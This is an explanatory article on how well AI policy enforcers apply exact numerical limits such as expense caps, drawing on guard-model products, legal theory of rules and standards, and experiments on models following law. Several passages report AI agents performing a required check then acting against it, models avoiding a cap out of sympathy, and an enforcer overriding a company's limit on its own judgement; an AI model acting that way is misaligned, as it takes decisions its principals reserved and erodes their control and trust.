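# Can AI policy enforcers apply exact numerical limits in written rules?

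## What enforcing a numerical rule involves

Many organisations now use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to check whether people and other software comply with a written policy. A company might use one to check expense claims against its travel rules or to screen a chatbot's answers before customers see them. A *learned policy enforcer* is a trained model that reads a written policy and decides whether a text or an action complies with it. These policies contain many exact numbers, such as spending caps, minimum ages, filing deadlines and maximum doses. A *bright-line threshold* is a number that alone determines whether a case complies. A *standard*, such as a rule covering "reasonable expenses", requires the enforcer to use judgment.

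Numerical limits make it easier to test how well an enforcer works because each case has a right answer. Two managers can disagree over whether a dinner was reasonable, and neither can show that the other is mistaken. But if the cap is 75 dollars and the dinner cost 78, an enforcer that approves it is wrong, and anyone with the receipt can prove it. Even so, few published tests isolate numerical limits; most score policy-following in general.

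### How an enforcer receives its policy

A *guard model* is a model, usually small and fast, trained to check another system's inputs, outputs or actions. Older guard models never see the written policy. Developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, and the model infers the line between them, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. This method is poorly suited to learning an exact number. If a policy sets a limit of 75 dollars but no training example falls between 70 and 80, the model can't learn the exact limit from the examples. If the company later raises the limit to 80 dollars, developers have to retrain the model.

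Newer guard models take the policy as an input, so editing a number in the policy text changes the rule at once. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, receive a policy along with the content to classify and return a conclusion with their reasoning. Mozilla.ai's documentation for running the same model, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, puts the policy in the system message (the standing text that comes before a conversation) and has the reply end in one word, VIOLATION or SAFE. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built guard models that apply user-defined policies and can either answer quickly or write out intermediate text first (*extended reasoning*). In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to judge an agent's recorded actions under whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI found, however, that classifiers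 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy text.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model prompted, without special training, to decide whether something complies with a rule. Bifrost's *Prompt Guardrails* describes a set-up in which software sends the judge the policy and the text to check, and the judge returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a short reason. The default prompt is to block only clear violations and allow anything ambiguous or uncertain. Content also goes through by default if the judge times out or returns something unreadable. Bifrost advises customers to use deterministic tools wherever a condition "has an exact representation", as a spending cap does once the amount is known. One such tool is a *coded check*, which is ordinary program code that compares a value with a limit and gives the same answer every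 time.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as sending email or issuing refunds. Often only the agent itself checks its actions against the policy. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 65 office tasks, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread email, and the handbook contains the rules that determine the right response. For every task, the researchers changed details such as the dollar amount that requires a manager's approval, or whether a lab result stays valid for six or twelve months, so that an agent could not succeed by remembering a similar handbook. The scores cover whole tasks, though, not just the thresholds.

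### Two receipts, step by step

Suppose a company's travel policy contains this sentence: "Meals up to 75 US dollars a day are reimbursed; anything above needs a manager's approval." An employee in Tokyo submits two receipts for the same day, 6,300 yen for lunch and 5,400 yen for dinner. The company has set the exchange rate at 150 yen to the dollar. The total is 11,700 yen, or 78 dollars, so the claim needs a manager's approval.

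Ramp, an expense-management company, sells an AI reviewer that does nearly this job. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the reviewer applies a customer's written policy to every card transaction and reimbursement. The product is a useful comparison for the steps that follow because the model does not handle some of them.

The enforcer first has to *find the rule*. This is trivial when the policy is one sentence, but in the handbooks that Panavas and colleagues used, a procedure in one section may depend on an authority defined in another, and two of the tasks include an outdated copy of the handbook among the files. An enforcer that uses last year's cap of 100 dollars can still approve a claim that breaks the current limit, even if it does everything else correctly. Ramp recommends keeping a policy to about ten pages and warns that its agent cannot interpret images or links, so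 the agent will miss a limit that appears only in a picture of a table.

Then the enforcer must *extract the amounts*. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier invoice-processing system that extracted data with 97.8% accuracy. The remaining errors can change the decision. If the enforcer misreads 6,300 as 5,300, the day's total comes to 71.33 dollars and the claim passes.

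*Deciding what counts* is the step where a numerical rule still needs some judgement. Suppose the dinner receipt includes a 600-yen beer, and another page of the policy excludes alcohol from meals. The meals then come to 11,100 yen, or 74 dollars, and no manager needs to review them. Companies can also build a margin into the cap. Ramp explains in *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* that its own policy uses the US government's daily travel rate plus 10%. The same margin would raise the limit on the Tokyo claim to 82.50 dollars, so 78 dollars would be allowed. But the limit would still be exact, and 82.60 dollars would exceed it.

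The enforcer must then *add up* the amounts, and failing to add them at all is a bigger risk than making an arithmetic error. The lunch cost 42 dollars and the dinner 36, for a total of 78. Each is far below 75, so an enforcer that checks receipts one at a time misses the violation. Ramp's agent evaluates each expense individually but can also use recent expense history as context, so enforcing a daily cap seems to depend on the agent receiving that history.

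*Converting* the total takes one division when the policy supplies the exchange rate. Choosing which day's rate to use is a separate problem. In Ramp's product, a currency service calculates the dollar value before the agent checks it against a limit such as $65, so the model doesn't have to do the division.

*Comparing* 78 with 75 is easy. The wording matters only when a case lands exactly on the limit, which is rarer but plausible. At a rate of 156 yen to the dollar, the same two receipts come to 75.00 dollars, which "up to 75" covers and "under 75" does not. Real rules differ on this point. Under the travel rules in eCFR's *Part 301-52—Claiming Reimbursement* (2025), US federal employees must file receipts for expenses "costing over $75", so a taxi ride at exactly 75 dollars needs none. The tax rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantiation requirements* (2014) set the line at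 "$75 or more", so an expense of exactly 75 dollars did need documents. A model that has seen both wordings many times could easily apply the wrong one.

The enforcer must next check for exceptions. That tax rule had two: lodging needed a receipt at any price, and transport charges needed none if a receipt was not readily available. So a 40-dollar room needed a receipt, while an 80-dollar taxi might not. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on safety policies with interacting rules about matters such as privacy and fraud. Once the policies included exceptions, these became the largest source of error for most of the models. A common mistake was to rely on one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and miss the context showing that the exception did not apply. The test concerns policy-following in general,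 but a model could plausibly make the same mistake with expenses, for example by applying an exception for client dinners because a memo contains the word "client".

Finally, the enforcer or the software around it has to *act*. The company's rule sends a 78-dollar claim to a manager, so rejecting it outright would also be a mistake. Ramp's agent recommends approval, review or rejection, and customers decide what follows. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains that they can let the agent approve expenses on its own below a chosen amount, such as 1,000 dollars, and send the rest to people. A ceiling of that size limits the worst loss, but it doesn't stop the agent from approving a 78-dollar day that the model has wrongly judged to be within policy. A correct check doesn't guarantee a correct action either. Panavas and colleagues saw agents perform a required check and then act against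 its result.

### How errors compound

Up to and including the comparison there are six steps: find, extract, decide, add, convert, compare. If each comes out right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all six are right is

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94.

Handling exceptions and taking action bring the number of steps to eight, which lowers the chance that every step succeeds to about 92% if each is 99% accurate. The result is very sensitive to the accuracy of each step. Six steps all succeed 99.4% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step, but only 73.5% of the time at 95%.

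*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a general formula for long tasks of any kind. If a model completes each step with accuracy *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *pᵗ*. Solving *pᵗ = s* gives the number of steps at which that chance falls to *s*, which is *t* = ln *s* / ln *p*. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance falls to 50% at just under 69 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself qualifies this arithmetic, noting that real models do not keep a constant accuracy from step to step and may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and finds that runs tend to go either well or badly off course. However, agents certainly can't be relied on to correct their errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen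 and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on general tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch an error in time.

A more basic reason not to read 94% as the share of correct verdicts is that a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. If the enforcer misreads 6,300 yen as 6,800, the day comes to 81.33 dollars instead of 78, and the claim still goes to the manager, as it should. So 94% is the chance that every step is right, and the verdict will be right somewhat more often. How much more often depends mostly on how far the case is from the limit. Misreading an amount by 1,000 yen changes the total by less than seven dollars, which is enough to put a 78-dollar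 claim under the cap but would not change the verdict on a 200-dollar claim.

### Missed violations, false blocks and boundary cases

An enforcer can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a case over the limit that the enforcer lets through, such as the 78-dollar day reimbursed without a manager's approval. A *false block* is a case within the limit that the enforcer stops or flags, such as a 74-dollar day held up for approval. Statisticians call these false negatives and false positives, and Zhang and colleagues count them that way for each rule in a policy. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. For a meal, a missed violation costs the company three dollars and a false block takes a minute or two of a manager's time, but a missed violation of a maximum dose could injure someone. Bifrost's defaults let uncertain content pass, which results in more missed violations but fewer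 false blocks. Ramp does the opposite and sends uncertain expenses to a person.

A *boundary case* is one whose true value is close to the threshold, and the tester chooses how close. For example, a band of 5% either side of 75 dollars runs from 71.25 to 78.75 dollars and includes the Tokyo claim.

Boundary cases are usually a small share of the total, so an average can almost completely hide errors on them. Suppose a company has 1,000 claims, 50 of them near the limit. Its enforcer judges 60% of those 50 correctly, little better than chance, and 99.5% of the other 950. It gets 30 of the close cases and about 945 of the others right, for an overall accuracy of about 97.5%. A second enforcer that is 97.5% accurate on both groups has the same average but makes only one or two mistakes near the limit, compared with 20 for the first.

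Average accuracy also depends on how close to the limit employees spend. An employee who knows that the cap is 75 dollars has some reason to spend close to it. If boundary cases grew from 5% of claims to 20%, the first enforcer's accuracy would fall to 91.6% even if the model stayed the same. A single overall figure is therefore hard to use. Ramp says that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% "while maintaining 99%+ accuracy", but it doesn't explain how it measured accuracy or break the figure down by distance from a limit. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show how accurate the enforcer is at 74 or 78 dollars.

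### Confidence cutoffs

Many enforcers also have a confidence threshold, which is easy to confuse with a numerical limit in the policy. In OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check*, developers write the policy for an LLM judge in one field and set a "confidence_threshold" in another. The judge returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the sample configuration, the threshold is 0.7, and a result with a confidence of 0.85 triggers the flag.

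The 0.7 cutoff sets how confident the model must be before a claim is blocked, and it is unrelated to the 75-dollar cap. Suppose the judge correctly finds the Tokyo claim over the cap but reports a confidence of 0.6. The claim goes through despite the correct finding, and the company misses a violation. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would catch it but would probably cause more false blocks, and the cap would still be 75 dollars. The score also doesn't measure how far a claim exceeds the cap, since a claim for 78 dollars breaks the rule just as definitely as one for 300.

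These scores may also carry little information. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* reports that language models readily offer a confidence of 70–80% and give almost the same score every time. With a cutoff of 0.7, nearly every such score would be at or just above the cutoff. Ramp's engineers stopped using the scores for expense approvals and had the model choose between approve, reject and needs review instead. They also let customers set fixed dollar limits, which ordinary code applies.

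## Why law draws lines at numbers

Lawmakers have long had to choose between fixed limits and human judgment. A legislature that wants safer roads can forbid driving above 60 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving at an unsafe speed. If it wants to protect immature people from bad bargains, it can set a minimum age for signing contracts, or it can tell judges to ask whether each person understood what they signed. Legal scholars call fixed limits like these *rules*, and they call the tests that rely on judgment *standards*. Their arguments show what an organisation gains by writing "75 dollars" instead of "reasonable" in a travel policy, and therefore what it loses if the enforcer misapplies the number.

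### The benefits and costs of a fixed number

*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) ranks laws by how mechanically an official can apply them. At one extreme, the official checks for a few easily recognised facts and responds in a fixed way. The main example, which Kennedy took from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering, is a law under which age alone determines whether someone can make binding contracts. At the other extreme are standards such as good faith and reasonableness. A judge applying one of these must find the facts and then weigh them against the law's purpose.

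Rules have two advantages in this account. They provide certainty, because people who know in advance when officials will intervene can plan accordingly. They also restrain officials, who might otherwise decide on grounds unrelated to the law's purpose, such as political bias or a bribe. If the law sets an age, for example, everyone can see whether the judge applied it.

A numerical limit fits its purpose imprecisely. Suppose lawmakers set the age of majority at 21 because they think immature people can't choose freely. The law will then stop some mature people of 19 from making contracts and hold some immature people of 22 to theirs. Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* when it catches cases that its purpose doesn't cover, and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases that its purpose does cover. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a speed limit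 of 60 punishes someone who drives safely at 65 on an empty road and permits 59 on a crowded, icy one. A cap on meals has the same fault, since 78 dollars may be sensible for a dinner in an expensive city and 74 extravagant in a cheap one. Kennedy even says that a rule requires officials to be arbitrary. Lawmakers who adopt one have decided that this arbitrariness does less harm than letting officials judge each person's maturity.

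That bargain depends on officials applying the number even when the result looks wrong. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the minimum driving age of 16 to distinguish two ways of deciding. One official treats the age as a rule of thumb for finding responsible drivers, and so would license a responsible 15-year-old. Another treats the age itself as a reason to refuse, however responsible the applicant is. For Schauer, only the second official is following a rule, because a rule exists only to the extent that the people applying it resist deciding by its purpose instead. Writing the 75-dollar cap into a travel policy therefore isn't enough to make it a rule. If a learned policy enforcer approves 78 dollars because the dinner seems reasonable, the company is in practice using a standard.

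Schauer calls the position in between rule-sensitive particularism, in which the official makes the best decision for each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A manager might approve the 78-dollar claim after asking whether the exception would encourage others to overspend. This can work well when the manager has good judgment, but it still lets the manager decide when the cap applies.

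Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate the argument that rules provide certainty, and puts more weight on how rules allocate power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers exceeding 55 miles per hour decides how fast each car was going, but not which speeds are unlawful or which speeders deserve to be let off. An officer told simply to "ensure safe driving" would decide far more. Similarly, a company that caps expenses decides how much is too much and leaves the reviewer to determine only how much was spent.

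Making an exception to a rule can also seem more innocent than extending it. A restaurant that admits a well-behaved guide dog despite a "no dogs" rule seems less presumptuous than one that extends the rule to bears and pigs. Schauer warns that this impression depends on a view about which errors are worse. An enforcer that allows 78 dollars may likewise seem less presumptuous than one that blocks 74, but both have replaced the company's number with their own.

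Scholars disagree about whether rules or standards are fairer. Sullivan (1992), in *The Supreme Court, 1991 Term*, used the distinction to explain divisions among US Supreme Court justices, including some who shared broadly conservative views. Supporters of rules say that fairness means treating people alike when the facts listed in the rule are the same. Supporters of standards reply that a rule can treat people differently even when they are alike in every way that matters. Both are right about numerical limits. Two employees who each spend 78 dollars are treated the same, but an employee who spends 75 is treated differently only because of a three-dollar difference.

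### How often the question comes up

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. Someone has to work out what the law requires, such as how fast a car can safely go on a given road. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a rule, but under a standard, drivers and courts have to do it each time the question comes up. Rules therefore usually cost more to create than standards but less to apply.

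It follows that frequency matters. Suppose a rule costs 50,000 dollars to write and 2 dollars each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10,000 to write and 12 to apply. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same for any others. The rule costs 40,000 more at the start and saves 10 on each decision, so the two cost the same after

(50,000 − 10,000) / (12 − 2) = 4,000 decisions.

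At 4,000 claims, the rule and the standard each cost 58,000 dollars. A company that expects only 1,000 claims would pay 52,000 for the rule and 22,000 for the standard, so it should write "reasonable expenses" and let managers decide. With 100,000 claims, the rule would cost 250,000 and the standard 1.21 million.

Kaplow counts the burden on people who have to interpret the law before they act, as well as the burden of official decisions. Almost all drivers look at speed limits, but few ever argue about their speed in court. If people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning a court settles afterwards. An employee who knows the cap on a dinner can check the menu against it, while one who knows only that the dinner must be reasonable has to guess what the reviewer will think.

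Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a rule can be very detailed and a standard can be applied crudely. Many complaints about rules are really about simple rules. For example, a company could replace its single meal cap with a table of caps for 40 cities, which would fit local prices better and still be a rule. But the table would take longer to write, and an enforcer could pick the wrong row. Kennedy saw a similar problem in laws that set different ages for voting, drinking, driving, marrying and making contracts. Each age is exact, but borderline cases can raise doubts about which one applies.

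### Small differences with large consequences

An exact limit doesn't have to produce a sharp change in outcome. Kolber, building on his 2014 article *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*, calls a law smooth when a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the outcome. A law is bumpy when most changes in the facts don't affect the outcome, but a small change at one point affects it a lot. A flat fine of $100 for any speeding is bumpy. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother, although the limit is equally exact in both.

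Kolber objects to bumpy laws because they punish people of nearly equal guilt very differently. In Arkansas, someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may face ten years on top of the ordinary sentence, while a seller one foot outside the zone faces no addition. Within the zone, selling at 100 feet instead of 900 makes no difference to the added time. Kolber is not satisfied by the usual defence that the law has to draw a line somewhere, because crossing the line need not have such a large consequence. The law could add one day in prison for every foot inside the zone. A sale beside the school would then add nearly three years, and a sale at 995 feet would add five days.

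Kolber accepts that smoothing has drawbacks. A court would have to establish how far inside the zone the sale took place, which is harder than establishing that it was inside. Fixed penalties may also give people clearer notice of the punishment they face, and they limit judges' discretion, which can reduce racial and other biases. He allows that bumpy sentencing could be more accurate when it prevents enough bias, but says that theorists offer little guidance on how to weigh bumpiness against bias. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) argues on economic grounds that penalties should not always rise smoothly with harm.

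Some responses are also all-or-nothing. In the discussion of *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that the police can't pull a driver 90% over. An expense system has the same problem when it can only decide whether to send a claim to a manager. Kolber concedes something similar about prison, where going from no nights to one is a much larger step than going from 999 to 1,000.

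The size of the jump also determines how much an enforcement error matters. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020), Kolber argues that smoother laws make people less vulnerable to lines drawn in the wrong place, and the same reasoning applies to lines that an enforcer misapplies. Suppose a speed camera reads one mile per hour too high. Under the flat fine, a driver exactly at the limit wrongly pays 100 dollars, and a driver 20 over pays nothing extra. If the fine is instead 10 dollars for each mile per hour over the limit, both drivers pay 10 dollars too much. Smoothing therefore makes wrongful charges more common but smaller. If an enforcer often misreads amounts slightly, smoothing is probably worthwhile when the penalty at the line is severe, but the benefit is less clear when the only consequence is a manager's brief review.

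### Why people stop just under a limit

A sharp cutoff also changes what people do. Suppose 100 employees would each spend between 70 and 80 dollars a day if there were no approval rule, with ten of them in each one-dollar interval. The company then requires a manager's approval for spending above 75 dollars. The 50 employees who would have spent more can avoid needing approval by spending a few dollars less. If 30 of them cut their spending to just under 75 dollars, 40 people instead of ten will spend between 74 and 75 dollars, and only 20 will spend more than 75. Employees who would have spent 71 or 72 dollars have no reason to change.

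Economists call this pattern *bunching*. Often it means the rule is working, since the company wanted people to spend less. But some employees may treat the cap as an allowance and spend up to it, and others may stay under it in ways that defeat its purpose, such as splitting one expense into several claims. Kennedy describes the classic worry that a "bad man" will "walk the line", exploiting the gaps in a rule to commit fraud without punishment. A vague standard might deter him better because he can't be sure what will be punished.

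Kennedy also gives the replies. A vague standard deters harmless conduct along with the harmful kind. It may not frighten people much if they doubt that a penalty will follow, and a mild but nearly certain penalty can be more effective. A clear rule also lets potential victims know that they need to look after themselves. These replies all assume that people learn the rules and respond to them, and Kennedy doubts that everyone does. Professional traders master exact legal forms, while poor consumers often don't know them, so a precise rule can favour whoever deals with it most often. Frequent travellers, for example, probably know their company's meal cap much better than someone on a first business trip.

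Bunching also gives a learned policy enforcer more boundary cases to judge.

### Whether cheap prediction removes the choice

If rules are preferable to standards mainly because standards are expensive to apply, a machine that applies standards cheaply should change the result. In the invented example, cutting the cost of applying the standard from 12 dollars to 2.50 raises the number of decisions needed for the rule to break even from 4,000 to 80,000. If the machine applies a standard as cheaply as a rule, the rule never makes up for being more expensive to write.

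Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett took this idea further in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They predicted that lawmakers would eventually state only a goal, such as safe roads, and machines would use data to turn it into a specific command for each situation, which they called a micro-directive. People would receive the command before they acted. A driver might learn that the limit on this road, in this rain, is 52 miles per hour. Micro-directives would combine the clear notice of a rule with the close fit of a standard, so lawmakers would no longer have to choose between the two.

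Frank Fagan and Saul Levmore were more cautious in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (2019). Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, so it works less well when the future differs from the past or when the data omit something important. They expected rules to spread where measurement is easy and prediction is accurate, and thought standards applied by people would remain better elsewhere.

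Both articles are mainly about finding the right command. Applying it is a separate task, and Casey and Niblett's proposal would make that task more common. After the machine sets the driver's limit at 52, someone or something still has to decide whether 53 exceeds it. The proposal would replace one exact limit with millions, and each would need reliable enforcement. Ordinary code can make the comparison when the speed is recorded as a number. The difficulty arises when an organisation gives a language model both the judgment and the comparison, because the organisation then relies on a learned system for a step that needs no prediction.

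### What an unreliable enforcer gives up

The weaker enforcer in the earlier example of 1,000 claims judges 60% of cases near the limit correctly. If its errors are random and equally common on either side of the cap, an employee who cuts a day's spending from 78 dollars to 74 lowers the chance of review only from 60% to 40%, when it should fall from 100% to zero. In general, if accuracy near the limit is *a*, the reward for getting under it is 2*a* − 1 of what it would be with perfect enforcement. That is 20% here, and would be 90% for an enforcer that was right 95% of the time.

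Employees therefore lose certainty near the cap, where they most need it. Someone who spent 40 dollars can still be confident of approval, but they would have been fairly confident under a vague standard too. A cautious employee near the cap might spend only 65 dollars to be safe, and the company would then discourage spending that its policy allows, as a vague standard does. Employees are also treated less equally. If the errors are independent, two identical 78-dollar claims get different verdicts 48% of the time.

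An enforcer's errors can be consistent. If it always lets claims through up to 80 dollars, the company has a hidden limit in place of the published one. Human enforcers do this too. The LessWrong commenter says driving 9 over the speed limit is legal in practice, and the police begin to act at around 11 over. This is one person's impression, but it shows how a consistent tolerance can preserve certainty for people who know about it. Employees who rely on the written policy would be at a disadvantage.

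The restraint on officials is easier to lose. A model that approves an over-limit expense of 78 dollars because the employee gave a sympathetic explanation has taken over the company's decision about how much is too much, which a model that merely misreads a digit has not done. The company can't tell which happened from the verdict alone, so it would have to test whether the model's decision changes when the explanation changes and the amount stays the same.

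The rule still saves money when the enforcer makes errors, but it saves less. The enforcer in this example makes about 25 errors per 1,000 claims. If each error costs 100 dollars to find and correct, the rule's cost per decision rises from 2 dollars to 4.50. If the standard still costs 12 dollars per decision, including the cost of its own errors, the break-even point rises from 4,000 decisions to about 5,300. For a company with 100,000 claims, the rule remains much cheaper. The answer would be different for a maximum dose, because no one can correct an error after the patient has taken the drug.

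Even if the model enforces a numerical cap badly, an auditor with the receipt can still prove an error, but only if someone checks. Employees have a reason to complain about false blocks and almost no reason to report missed violations, so a company that waits for complaints will hear mostly about false blocks.

### Limits and judgment in instructions to models

AI developers face the same choice when they write down how their models should behave, and they have recently leaned towards judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance around five broad values and dropped much of the detailed advice on style, though it kept firm boundaries. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. It gives reasons similar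 to Kennedy's: rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they can't anticipate every situation.

The absolute limits in these documents concern kinds of conduct, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and seldom involve an amount. A meal cap comes later, in a customer's instructions to the model. A model trained to look for the purpose behind its instructions might treat the cap as a rule of thumb in Schauer's sense. But that training could equally teach it that a company that writes an exact number usually means it.

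*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) made an early case for instructing AI through legal standards. Nay argued that no one can list the right action for every situation, and that standards such as a financial adviser's duty of loyalty come with a long record of how courts have applied them. On questions drawn from US court opinions about such duties, OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78% correctly, compared with 27% for a model from 2020. Nay also used speed limits to show that rules are less determinate than they look, citing an experiment in which 52 programmers coded the same limits and their programs issued different tickets.

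Much newer models can err by applying the law too rigidly or by relying on grounds it doesn't support. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence and law from 128 real criminal cases and compared each model's judgment with three written by lawyers. One recorded what the court decided, another applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and a third relied on legally unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6's judgment was closest to the court's decision in 120 cases and to the rigid judgment in seven of the other eight. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, missed the court's decision in 84 cases, and in 58 of those its judgment was closest to the unsupported one. When the other models erred, the commercial ones also leaned toward the rigid judgment and the open-weight ones toward the unsupported one, though the strongest models made too few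 errors to measure their lean precisely.

When enforcing a spending cap, it would be safer for a model to apply the rule too literally than too loosely. But the cases in *JusticeAxis* concern charges and sentences, where courts are supposed to weigh the circumstances, and the benchmark doesn't test numerical limits separately. A model that is too rigid with a criminal statute could still be too lenient with an employee who goes three dollars over the cap.

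## Experiments on following the letter of a rule

Several experiments have tested whether people and language models apply a rule as written when other considerations, such as sympathy for one side or the rule's purpose, favor a different outcome. The best recent models followed the law perfectly in one of these experiments, but in another the purpose of a rule swayed every model. Almost none of the test cases depends on a number, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models would apply a 75-dollar cap.

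### A choice between two states' laws

In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes each to decide which state's law applied to a car accident, a routine legal question. In the case, a woman was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would make the driver pay all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

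Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case, each with two options, to make eight versions. The first was where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was which of the two people seemed more deserving, for example because one was a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

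The two courts should therefore always reach opposite answers. If the accident happened in Kansas, a Wyoming judge should apply Kansas law and its cap, and a South Dakota judge should apply Nebraska law and award the full amount. Only 32 of the 61 judges (52%) chose the law that the design counted as correct, including 10 of the 13 under the rule and 22 of the 48 under the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect.

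In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times, and GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs. They then repeated the experiment with other models, most of them older.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
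| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50%, about what guessing would produce, because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. It apparently applied the law of the state where both people lived, regardless of what the court's own law required. An AI expense reviewer with the same fault would apply a familiar cap from its training instead of the one in the policy.

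GPT-4o made mistakes only under the standard. In 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, it used where the two people lived at the time of the trial, although the legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. Human judges made the same mistake in nine of their 17 wrong decisions on the same facts.

GPT-5's perfect scores come from 200 runs on eight versions of a single case, so they show that the model is consistent but not that it would do as well on other cases. Posner and Saran checked whether the experiment might have been in the model's training data. GPT-5 could not identify where the materials came from, and several times it wrongly credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

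The design also has a flaw that both pairs of researchers acknowledge. Wyoming and South Dakota differ in what their law says as well as in whether it is a rule or a standard. A judge who thinks the place of the accident should matter would follow the law more often in Wyoming, even without any special respect for rules. Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard has only one right answer, since it lets courts weigh several connections and consider which state has the better law. Some of the 26 South Dakota judges whose decisions counted as wrong may have been using discretion that the standard gave them. The fairest comparison is therefore under the Wyoming rule, where GPT-5 was right in all 100 runs and the judges were right in ten of 13 cases. That gap is smaller, and the sample of judges is very small.

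The judges chose the state with a numerical cap on damages in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages. The sample is too small to establish this, but both judges who avoided the cap in Wyoming invoked a "public policy exception". GPT-4o and both Llama models also showed reluctance to apply the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. A model that avoids a damages cap because the result seems harsh might also avoid a spending cap for that reason.

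Still, the judges and the models only had to decide which state's law governed, which is a question of legal doctrine. They did not have to compare 750,000 with 250,000, so a perfect score is no evidence that a model can do arithmetic or judge an amount close to a limit.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

The speed-limit experiment that Nay cited used a numerical limit, but people wrote the enforcement code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented it in a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which later became a chapter of Froomkin and Calo's *Robot Law* (2016). They gave 52 programmers the speeds recorded by a car's on-board computer and the speed limits on its route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

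Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the instructions given to the programmers, who were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to complete the task. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second group also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The researchers explained the specification aloud to a third group as well.

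The drive lasted about an hour. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, especially those in the group following the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

Comparing two speeds is trivial for a program, so the disagreement came from choices that the law had left open. Suppose the limit is 60 miles per hour, the sensor takes a reading every second, and a car spends three minutes at 62. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets. One that counts each continuous stretch of speeding as an offence issues one ticket, or three if the car briefly drops to 59 twice. If the programmer samples the data only once a minute, the program that tickets each reading issues about three. A program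 that allows 5 miles per hour of tolerance, as many police officers do, issues none.

Besides being lenient, the tolerance protects drivers who try to obey the limit but could otherwise get tickets. The car in the experiment exceeded the limit on hilly roads even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

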